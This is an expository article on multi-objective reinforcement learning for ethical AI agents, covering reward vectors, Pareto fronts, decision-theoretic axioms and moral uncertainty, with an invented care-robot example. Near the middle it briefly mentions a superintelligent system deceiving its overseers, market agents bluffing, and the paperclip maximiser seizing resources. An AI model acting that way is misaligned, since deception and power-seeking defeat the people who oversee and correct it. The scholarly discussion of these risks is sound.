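# Multi-objective reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical agents

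## Reinforcement learning with more than one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is normally a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces that number with a list, with one entry for each thing the designer cares about, and keeps the entries separate while the program learns. Researchers have applied it to problems such as running a reservoir, where generating power, irrigating fields and preventing floods are competing goals. Since at least 2018, some of them have also proposed it for machines that must behave ethically. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observed in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI differ in many ways, but all require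 a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. A designer who accepts the proposal still has to settle what each entry in the list stands for and who may trade one against another.

### The case of a single reward

The *agent* is the program that learns, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the *state*, meaning the aspects of the situation that affect what happens next, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. An *episode* is a run from a starting state to a natural end.

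Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) use blackjack as an example. The player draws cards and tries to beat the dealer's total without going over 21. Each hand is an episode. The state is the player's current total (from 12 to 21), the card the dealer is showing, and whether the player holds an ace that can still count as eleven, giving 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 states. The player can either take another card or stop. The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

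A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state, or with what probability to do it. "Stop at 20 or 21, otherwise take another card" is a complete policy for blackjack. To judge a policy one needs the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. For a short task, a designer can set γ to 1 and add the rewards without discounting.

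Because cards fall by chance, the same policy earns different returns on different hands, so a policy's *value* is its expected return. A blackjack policy that wins 40 hands in 100, draws 10 and loses 50 has a value of −0.1. The McGill slides describe a simple way to estimate the value of each state. The agent plays many hands with the policy, records the return that follows each state's first appearance in a hand, and averages these returns for each state. It can then shift the policy towards actions that lead to better averages and start again.

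This structure of states, actions and rewards is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Because the value of a policy is an ordinary number, one of any two policies has the higher value or they tie, so "the best policy" has a definite meaning.

### From a number to a list

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the standard definition of a *multi-objective Markov decision process*. It has six parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $T$ with which actions lead from one state to another, a discount factor $\gamma$, the probabilities $\mu$ of the possible starting states, and a reward function

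$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d, \quad d \ge 2.$$

Only the reward function differs from the ordinary case. For each combination of state, action and next state, it returns a list of $d$ numbers instead of a single number. This list is the *reward vector*, and $d$ is the number of objectives, which can be large. For example, Beliakov and colleagues, cited by Hayes and colleagues, discuss about seventeen objectives relevant to buying a tank.

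The value of a policy π becomes a list too. This *value vector* holds the expected total for each objective:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2 \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots \mid \pi, \mu\right].$$

For a given policy, the arithmetic is the same as before, done once per objective, and the averaging method from the blackjack slides would work for each objective separately. However, the definition uses the same discount factor for every objective. A designer who discounts later deliveries also discounts later injuries at the same rate, which someone who cares about the injuries might not want.

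A policy that looks only at the present state is enough when there is one reward and the state is fully visible, but with several rewards it can help to also keep track of the rewards received so far. Hayes and colleagues credit this result to White (1982).

### A care robot with two objectives

In the following example, a patient's compliance with treatment competes with the patient's autonomy. The case and all its numbers are invented to illustrate the definitions.

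A care robot looks after a patient who should take ten doses of a drug. An episode is one course of ten doses, and γ is 1. At each dose the robot can either insist, staying until the patient takes the drug, or ask once and accept the answer. The compliance reward is 0.1 for each dose the patient takes. The autonomy reward is 0.1 for each dose on which the robot asks once and accepts the answer, whatever it is. Suppose the robot insists on the first dose and asks on the next two, and the patient agrees to the second and refuses the third. The reward vectors, with compliance first, are (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1), and the running total is (0.2, 0.2).

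The robot's designers have five policies to choose from:

| Policy | What the robot does, on average over many courses | Compliance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Insists on every dose | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| P2 | Leaves 1.2 doses in ten to the patient | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| P3 | Leaves 3 doses in ten to the patient | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| P4 | Leaves 4.5 doses in ten to the patient | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| P5 | Leaves every dose to the patient | 0.5 | 1.0 |

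These numbers are based on the assumption that insisting damages the relationship. Under P5, the patient takes half of the doses the robot leaves up to them, compared with only a third under P3.

### Comparing value vectors

Some comparisons between value vectors need no view about which objective matters more. One vector *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

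$$\mathbf{V} \succ_P \mathbf{V}' \iff V_i \ge V'_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } V_j > V'_j \text{ for some } j.$$

Choosing a sixth policy with scores of (0.7, 0.3) would be a mistake, because P3 has the same autonomy score and a higher compliance score. None of the five policies in the table dominates another in this way, because compliance falls and autonomy rises with each row down.

The *Pareto front* is the set of value vectors that no other available vector dominates. On a chart with compliance on the horizontal axis and autonomy on the vertical axis, a point is on the front if no other point lies directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to its right. All five points here are on the front. Hayes and colleagues define the front as a set of policies, whereas *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the set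 of policies the "Pareto set" and the set of their value vectors the front. This section uses "front" in the second sense.

Choosing a single policy from the front requires a *combining rule*, meaning any function or ordering that ranks value vectors. Researchers call the rule a utility function or a scalarization function when it is a function $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ that turns the vector into one number. Different rules can lead to different policies. Adding the two scores puts P5 first, with 1.5 against 1.0 for P1. Comparing compliance first, and using autonomy only to break ties, puts P1 first. The rule applies to totals, never to the reward at a single step, and the choice of policy can depend on whether those are the expected totals or the totals of each episode.

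Researchers usually assume that the rule is increasing in every objective, so that more compliance with no loss of autonomy never makes a policy rank lower. Such a rule never ranks a Pareto-dominated policy above one that dominates it, so a designer can discard the (0.7, 0.3) policy before anyone decides the relative importance of compliance and autonomy.

The most common rule is *linear scalarization*, which multiplies each objective by a fixed positive weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. The *convex hull* is the part of the Pareto front that some choice of weights can select. In symbols, $\mathbf{V}$ belongs to it if there is a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ for which

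$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}' \text{ for every other available } \mathbf{V}'.$$

The hull consists of the points on the chart that a string would touch if it were pulled tight around all the points from the upper right. In the care example, the string runs straight from P1 to P5 and leaves the other three points inside, so no choice of weights selects them.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) describes the hull differently, as the set of policies that no mixture of other policies dominates. A mixture chooses between policies at random, for instance by tossing a coin before each course of treatment to decide between P1 and P5. The care robot is not allowed to do this. Hayes and colleagues, writing about medical treatment in general, remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines, and a coin toss over whether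 to override a refusal seems no better.

### Turning ethical considerations into rewards

Ethical considerations have to be expressed as numbers in this framework. A rule can become a penalty, such as −1 each time the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise. Concern for a person can become a score that tracks some measure of how that person fares. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a setting that calls for both. A delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge, where it can knock people into the water, and anyone who falls in will drown unless the robot rescues them. A designer might score the delivery in one entry, penalise collisions in a second and reward rescues in a third. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes other divisions, with one objective per value, such as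 personal freedom or environmental impact, or one per stakeholder, where each entry represents everything a particular person wants. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) suggests assigning an entry to each virtue.

Dargasz points out that attaching numbers to the outcomes of actions fits most naturally with consequentialism, which judges actions purely by their results. The formal definition of reward leaves somewhat more room for other moral views, because the reward may depend on the action as well as on the state that follows, so a designer can penalise a lie that harms nobody. But an agent that maximises its total reward will still tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, which a person who thinks lying is forbidden would refuse to do. Many designers who want to encode duties therefore put them outside the reward, as constraints on what the agent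 may do. Ghasemi and Crowley find that approach brittle when a situation is ambiguous or new.

Virtues pose a different problem because, on the traditional account that Ghasemi and Crowley mention, a virtue is a mean between two extremes. Generosity is one example, since a person can give away too much. If the entry for generosity measured the amount given, giving more would always count as at least as good under an increasing combining rule, so the designer has to score closeness to the mean instead.

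A person either writes each of these rewards by hand or trains a model to predict how people would judge the agent's conduct, so each reward depends on somebody's interpretation. The care robot receives its autonomy reward whenever it accepts a refusal. Even with the reward split in two, it receives the same 0.1 whether the patient has thought the matter over or is too confused to understand the question, and a doctor might say that in the second case the robot has not respected the patient's autonomy.

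Vamplew and Foale's group regard the lack of suitable human feedback as a significant obstacle to learning the rewards from people. They single out PRISM, a dataset from Kirk and colleagues, as a major step forward. In it, people rated the output of language models separately on qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. Its content is entirely in English, though, and the raters were online workers.

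## Deciding whether one reward is enough

Before deciding what each entry in a reward vector stands for, a designer has to decide whether to use a vector. Combining every consideration into one number in advance gives the agent an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, for which the theory is simpler and the algorithms are more mature.

In 2018, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues made an early argument against relying on a single reward. They observed that the frameworks proposed for constraining AI all involve factors that may conflict. The standard approach to rational choice gives each outcome a single score, its *utility*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A designer can write each framework as a utility function, but they argue that this approach handles conflict badly, because when factors are summed, a large enough gain on one outweighs any loss on another. They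 propose keeping the utilities in a vector and choosing between vectors with a non-linear rule, for example one that counts efficiency only once an action is safe enough.

The first step is hard to dispute, but it proves little on its own. Someone choosing a flat must weigh the rent against the distance to work, but they can still rank all the flats and record the ranking with a single number for each. The argument therefore depends on the second step, and on whether ethical considerations combine in a way that one number cannot represent.

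### The "reward is enough" exchange

Three years later, four DeepMind researchers defended the single reward on different grounds in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They suggested that intelligence, with all the abilities that belong to it, can arise from pursuing one reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals who might steal them. AlphaZero learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It still discovered new opening sequences, and the same method worked for chess. Their most extreme example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, build tools, persuade people to help and set up a company.

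This hypothesis concerns abilities. Silver and his colleagues, who include Richard Sutton, distinguish it from Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. The difference matters for ethics because an agent could acquire all these abilities while pursuing an appalling goal. "Reward is enough" suggests that intelligence may emerge under many different rewards. If so, the pebble collector would become very capable and still place no value on the people who live near the beach.

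"Reward is enough" discusses goals only briefly. It states that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and it classes multi-objective learning among the specialised problems whose solutions do not usually generalise.

In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that vector rewards are more general than single rewards. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. They concede that one reward may be enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others. They doubt that it can account for social intelligence or the full human use of language, since a speaker may want both to persuade someone and to keep their trust.

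They also appeal to biology. Animals respond to hunger, thirst, pain and many other drives, and the body uses taste, signals from digestion and the concentration of the blood just to monitor salt intake. One region of the brain may value different things on a common scale, but their relative values keep shifting, with food counting for more when the animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against a single reward, because a reward can depend on the animal's state, including its hunger, and so could shift in the same way.

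The exchange mixes four claims: that one reward cannot represent the right preferences, that an agent cannot learn well from it, that designers find it hard to write down, and that people find it hard to adjust or explain afterwards. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can accept some and reject others.

### What a single number can represent

The strongest formal defence of one reward comes from the theory of rational choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, worked out when a person's preferences match the maximisation of an expected number. The preferences in question are between *lotteries*, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theory has four conditions, or axioms:

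| Axiom | What it requires for any lotteries A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | The order of A and B stays the same if a chance event, with the same probability in both cases, may replace either of them with C |
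| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome a number and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number:

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(a_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,u(b_i).$$

Here $\succsim$ means "at least as good as", and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that A and B give to their outcomes $a_i$ and $b_i$. The numbers assigned to outcomes are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

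In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi extended this result to groups. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, restate his theorem as follows. Each of $k$ people has a utility function $U_i$, the group has a utility function $U_G$, and whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. Then, up to a constant,

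$$U_G = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_kU_k.$$

Because of the indifference condition, the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries averages each member's expected utilities for them, and it also averages the group's two utilities. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve averages.

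Applied to objectives instead of people, the theorem is an argument against non-linear combining rules. A designer who accepts the axioms for each objective and for the overall ranking, and who agrees that nothing besides the objectives matters, has to add the objectives up with fixed weights. The theorem does not determine the weights.

The condition on indifference is demanding. Suppose two patients share a room, and a doctor can choose between two treatments. With one, a coin toss decides whether both patients recover or neither does, and with the other, it decides which of them recovers. Each patient has an even chance either way, so each is indifferent, and the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. Someone who minds the inequality in the second case would disagree. If equality were added as a third objective, the designer could still use a weighted sum, but only after noticing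 that equality was missing.

### Which axioms ethical preferences might break

If an ethical view violates any of the theorem's axioms, no single number represents it. The defence of one reward might therefore fail at each axiom.

Completeness fails if two considerations cannot be compared. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, and they distinguish incomparability from indifference, such as between an apple and a banana. Assigning each option a single number cannot capture this distinction, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Pareto dominance can, because it leaves many pairs of value vectors unranked. The agent still has to act, though, and its choice between incomparable options will look like a preference to an observer.

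Bowling and colleagues regard transitivity as straightforward because they think no coherent goal can contain a cycle. Independence is easier to dispute. Suppose a robot has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients, Ana and Ben, and giving the dose to either would be equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin to decide is no better than giving the dose to Ben, but many people would say the toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised a case of this kind against Harsanyi in 1967. A defender of the axiom can answer that "Ben receives the dose after a fair toss" and "Ben receives the dose because the robot picked him" are different outcomes. This preserves independence, but the reward must then depend on how the decision was made as well as on who received the drug.

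Limits on acceptable risk also break independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another within bounds. As an invented example, suppose a delivery robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its chance of injuring someone each day to at most 1%. Route A injures nobody and delivers 5 parcels. Route B has a 2% chance of injuring someone and delivers 10, so the robot has to prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot goes out at all. Planning to take route B then carries a 1% risk and delivers 5 parcels on average, against 2.5 for route A, so the robot should prefer B. This reversal is hard to defend, because on days when the robot does go out, it takes a route with twice the permitted risk.

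Continuity is the axiom that ethical views seem most likely to reject, because some people hold that certain wrongs are worse than any quantity of lesser ones. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give this idea a precise form. They suppose that one outcome, such as a critical safety failure, is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. No gamble between a good outcome and this one can then be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, so continuity fails. The mathematician Melvin Hausner had shown in 1954 that the other three axioms, without continuity, lead to a vector of utilities in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with a single infinitely bad outcome, the vector has exactly two entries:

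$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\ u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe} \\ (-1,\ 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is the infinitely bad outcome.} \end{cases}$$

Here $u'$ is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes. The expected value of the first entry is minus the probability of disaster, and the second entry matters only when comparing lotteries with the same probability of disaster. This is the clearest formal case for a vector, since the second dimension follows from the preferences themselves.

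It is less clear that people have such preferences when probabilities are small. A patient who declines a flu vaccine runs a slightly higher risk of dying, and most doctors accept the refusal. A care robot that put survival strictly first would insist on every vaccine, however small the gain in safety. Two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk of death, so the patient's autonomy would almost never affect the robot's choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. Designers can soften the priority with a threshold, but thresholds bring back the kind of reversal seen with the delivery robot.

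Strict priority makes more sense for rules about the agent's own conduct. A robot can usually guarantee that it tells no lies, so many of its policies tie at zero lies, and lower-priority objectives can break the tie.

### Rewards that arrive step by step

The four axioms yield one number for a whole history of events. An agent normally receives its reward in instalments, each of which depends only on the present state and action. Researchers call this a *Markov reward*. Bowling and colleagues examine the gap between the two. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, there is no difficulty, because each instalment can equal the change in the utility of the history. For a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, without discounting, a person faces two possible histories with equal probability and does not mind which of them a given event precedes.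 Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, which may vary from event to event, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the event $t$ placed before it. The authors present this as a full list of the conditions under which Sutton's reward hypothesis holds, and they neither confirm nor reject it outright.

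Moral judgments often depend on the past, which conflicts with the fifth axiom. Accepting a refusal matters more if the robot has promised not to insist, and an apology has value only after a wrong. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. They also provide efficient algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible and, if it is, construct the reward. One of their counterexamples can be read as a moral rule that a robot must treat two patients in the same condition alike. It may insist with both or ask both, but not insist with one and ask the other. If a Markov reward made both permitted policies optimal, insisting and asking would be equally good with each patient, so insisting with one and asking the other would also be optimal.

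In both cases, one reward is enough if the state records the earlier event, whether that is the promise or how the robot treated the first patient. Adding a second reward without that record would not help.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward ranks every policy in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards gives that order too. Outside trivial cases, therefore, no Markov reward can reproduce a lexicographic ordering, a rule that uses only the worst-scoring objective, a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets, or a constraint. Skalse and Abate also prove a similar result about risk. A cautious person might prefer a policy that reliably collects 5 units of reward to one that collects 11 half of the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. No Markov reward can reproduce this caution by transforming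 the original totals, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, because the totals can only be shifted or rescaled.

This is compatible with the remark by Silver and colleagues that one reward can represent attitudes to risk, because they let the reward depend on the entire history, so it need not be Markov. A cautious agent that remembers its winnings can therefore follow a single reward. A single reward can also represent any numerical rule that combines the totals within each episode before averaging across episodes, since such a rule assigns one number to each history. A non-linear rule applied to expected totals generally violates independence, even if the agent has memory.

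The claim about representation therefore holds for some preferences, including strict priorities and rules that limit average risk, but not for every conflict between moral considerations.

### Learning from one reward

The evidence that agents learn badly from a single reward is weaker. AlphaZero learned Go from one number at the end of each game. Vamplew and colleagues point out that splitting a reward into several related ones can speed up learning, and that taste gives an animal immediate feedback about food whose benefits arrive later. Silver and colleagues also accept that an agent may use additional signals to help it maximise its reward. A designer can supply such signals without making them objectives, so faster learning is no reason to treat moral considerations as separate goals.

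Skalse and Abate explain why imperfect learning is a problem for a single reward. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal under some Markov reward. But agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the flawed policies that training produces. Suppose a designer wants a robot to avoid collisions above all else, and gives it one point per parcel and −1,000 per collision. The best policy delivers 8 parcels with no collisions and scores 8. Training produces two other policies. One delivers 6 parcels with a collision on one run in 1,000 and scores 5. The other delivers 8 parcels with a collision on two runs in 1,000 and scores 6. The reward ranks the more dangerous policy higher, even though its optimal policy is the one the designer wanted.

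Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that has only observed the total reward has no basis for adapting if its goal shifts. If it observes each component, it can learn about goals it is not currently pursuing, and can switch almost at once when people revise the weights. This benefit applies even when the combining rule is a plain weighted sum.

### Writing the reward down

The last part of the reply by Vamplew and colleagues covers the safety and ethics of general AI, and much of it concerns specification. They compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They also describe software agents that trade electricity for households and might increase their reward by bluffing in the market, which society would not accept. They think several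 rewards are easier to specify than one that captures everything, but they offer no experiment to support this.

Neither example depends on the number of rewards. The paperclip machine is dangerous because nobody included human welfare in its goal, and a reward vector with entries for paperclips and electricity use would also leave it out. Using a vector also doesn't correct an entry that measures the wrong thing.

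Separate rewards let the designer postpone deciding how to trade one objective against another. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Their efficient algorithm builds a reward from preferences that satisfy their axioms, so in theory the designer only has to state their preferences. But this means answering the kind of question that the continuity axiom assumes has an answer, such as how large a risk of injury is exactly as bad as arriving ten minutes late. Few people can answer with confidence, and an engineer may not have the authority to answer. With separate rewards, the designer can measure injuries and delays first and choose the exchange rate once there are policies to compare.

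Some moral considerations are difficult to express in any number of ordinary rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. For any one environment, a designer can write a reward that matches this instruction by working out which states allow a return, but no single reward matches it in all environments. A patient's autonomy is similar because it depends on what the patient could have chosen as well as what they did choose. An ordinary reward for autonomy has the same limitation whether it is used alone or as one entry in a vector.

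### Adjusting and explaining the trade-off

Vamplew and colleagues argue most persuasively about what happens after deployment. Philosophers disagree about ethics, moral values differ between cultures and political groups, and priorities change over time, so nobody should expect to choose the right trade-off on the first attempt. The engineers who write the rewards are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be responsible for how others use the system.

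One proposal is a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first computes a set of policies that covers the possible rules for combining objectives. A policy that fits the current rule is then selected and used, and an overseer reviews the results. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can choose another policy without retraining the system. If the system's predictions were wrong, it needs more training, and if a consideration was missing, the designers have to add an objective.

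One example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal, but it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged goods and lost production. If it can estimate its own uncertainty about the trade-off, it can ask a responsible person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, so the system has to act at once and report its choice for later review.

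Separate objectives also allow better explanations. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a system with one reward can report little more than the state it perceived and the fact that its action had the highest expected reward. A system with several can report how well it expected each alternative to do on each objective, so a reviewer can see whether it misjudged the consequences or made a trade-off that people reject.

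These advantages remain even for someone who accepts all the axioms and therefore uses fixed weights, because they can still record each component and show how the choice would change under other weights. The case for separate rewards is strongest here, since it requires only that people may want to question or revise the weights. Its weakness is that the reports may be unreliable. The paper acknowledges that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways that people cannot follow, and separate objectives would not prevent either.

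## Deciding what each reward stands for: plural values or uncertainty between theories

Anyone who revises the weights on ethical rewards needs to know what the weights represent. Suppose the care robot has a weight of 0.6 on the patient's health and 0.4 on the patient's autonomy. Its designer may believe that both matter and that health matters somewhat more. Another designer may believe that only one of them ultimately matters, think it 60% likely to be health, and choose the same weights. The second designer's weights are *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

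*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, while *moral uncertainty* is not knowing which moral theory is correct. Robots built on either idea can have the same rewards, weights and policy. The difference matters when a robot can ask a question before acting or has to deal with a person whose claim it has overridden.

### Several values that all count

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not going. Ross thinks the person should break the promise. A utilitarian would agree, because preventing the accident does more total good. Ross rejects that explanation because, if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, he would not hesitate to keep the promise. He concludes that a promise has moral weight of its own.

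Ross calls a consideration like this a *prima facie duty*, meaning a feature of an act, such as keeping a promise, that would make the act one's duty if it had no other morally significant features. He disliked the name because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that might turn out to be false, whereas he meant a fact about the situation. His list covers keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), all of these except justice and self-improvement are basic, and the five basic duties differ in weight. It takes a substantial benefit to justify injuring someone, and promises generally weigh more than the general good. Isaiah Berlin, a later Oxford philosopher, held a similar view of politics,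 in which goods such as liberty and equality can conflict and choosing one may mean losing something valuable.

A designer can give each of Ross's prima facie duties an entry in the reward vector and a weight, but using a rule to combine the entries into a verdict conflicts with his view. He holds that no principle leads from the duties to a verdict on a particular act, and he compares the verdict to a judgment about the beauty of a poem. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) write in *Deontological ethics* that he denies there is an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty.

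Ross also thinks that a duty binds more or less strongly depending on the circumstances. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise this point against a system that ranks its ethical values in one fixed order. They note that saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but most philosophers accept that in other situations a promise could matter more than a child's welfare. A designer can allow for this by making the penalty for a broken promise larger in some states than in others. But then someone has to judge how much each duty weighs in each kind of situation, which fixed weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

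### One right theory, not yet known

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she has to give it away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

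The book represents her state of mind as credences in several theories. Each theory scores the options for *choiceworthiness*, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing them. The default rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

$$EC(A) = C(T_1)\,CW_1(A) + C(T_2)\,CW_2(A) + \dots$$

Here $C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the score that theory gives to option $A$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has a credence of 0.3 in a demanding theory that scores the nets at 10 and the meal at 0, and a credence of 0.7 in a relaxed theory that scores the nets at 0 and the meal at 1. The nets then score 3 and the meal 0.7, so she should buy the nets, although she thinks the relaxed theory is more likely to be true. The calculation makes the large assumption that a point means the same in both theories, and MacAskill and his co-authors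 defend other rules for cases where it fails.

They write of "the true moral theory", and the rival theories exclude one another, so at most one can be right. They also distinguish an act that is right according to the true theory from an *appropriate* act, which a rational and conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer. If the relaxed theory is true, the meal was more choiceworthy, but Alice's donation is still appropriate.

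MacAskill and colleagues allow an entry in the vector to stand for one side of a narrow dispute, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, instead of a complete theory. A reward's name therefore doesn't reliably show what the reward stands for. A reward for "harm the agent causes itself" could express a value the designer accepts, or a position in the dispute over killing and letting die to which the designer gives some credence.

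### Why the same weights give the same policy

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, write expected choiceworthiness as an ordinary reward:

$$R(s, a, s') = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s, a, s'),$$

where $W_i$ is theory $i$'s score for a step and $C_i$ is its credence. This is linear scalarization with credences in place of importances. For the care robot with five policies, any weight on compliance above two thirds selects P1, which insists on every dose, and any weight below two thirds selects P5, which leaves every dose to the patient. A designer who gives compliance 70% of the importance and one who is 70% sure that only compliance matters will build the same robot.

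Some designers will be in both positions, because pluralism is itself a theory they can be uncertain about. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.5 in a theory on which only welfare matters, and 0.5 in a pluralist theory that gives welfare and promises equal weight. Multiplying each theory's weights by its credence and adding the results gives welfare a weight of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and promises a weight of 0.25. Someone who sees only these two weights cannot tell that further argument might raise the weight on promises to 0.5 or lower it to 0, but should never raise it to 1.

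### Whether to ask first

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts, A and B. A scores 1 and B scores 0 under one theory, and the scores are reversed under a second. The first theory has weight 0.6 and the second 0.4. Before acting, the agent can ask a question that settles which theory is true, if either is. Asking lowers the final score by 0.1.

| | Weights are credences | Weights are fixed importances |
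|---|---|---|
| Do A now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do B now | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then choose | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |

If the weights are credences, the agent expects a 0.6 chance of learning that A is right and a 0.4 chance of learning that B is right. Either way, it then does the right act and scores 1, minus the 0.1 penalty for asking. If the weights are importances, there is no fact about which consideration is the real one, so the answer changes nothing. The agent does A anyway and loses 0.1 by asking.

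The value of 0.9 depends on the adviser being perfectly reliable. If the adviser is right only 70% of the time, following the advice earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as doing A immediately, so an adviser who is right less often than that is not worth consulting. It is hard to say who could meet that standard for moral theories, or how anyone would check.

The value of 0.5 depends on the importances being known. Ross thinks that people are often unsure which duty is stronger, and that they take a moral risk whatever they do. Suppose a pluralist thinks it equally likely that the true importances are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.3 and 0.7. These average to the same 0.6 and 0.4. If asking reveals the true importances, the agent chooses A in the first case, worth 0.9, and B in the second, worth 0.7. The average is 0.8, or 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for asking, which is better than the 0.6 expected from choosing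 A without asking. A pluralist can therefore have good reason to ask, but the losing consideration will still matter whatever the answer is.

### Cake or Death

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) model an agent that treats its moral weights as credences. They assume a single "true" ethical utility function that the agent cannot observe directly. They formalize the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent holds probabilities about the hidden part of the state. Here, that part includes the true utility function.

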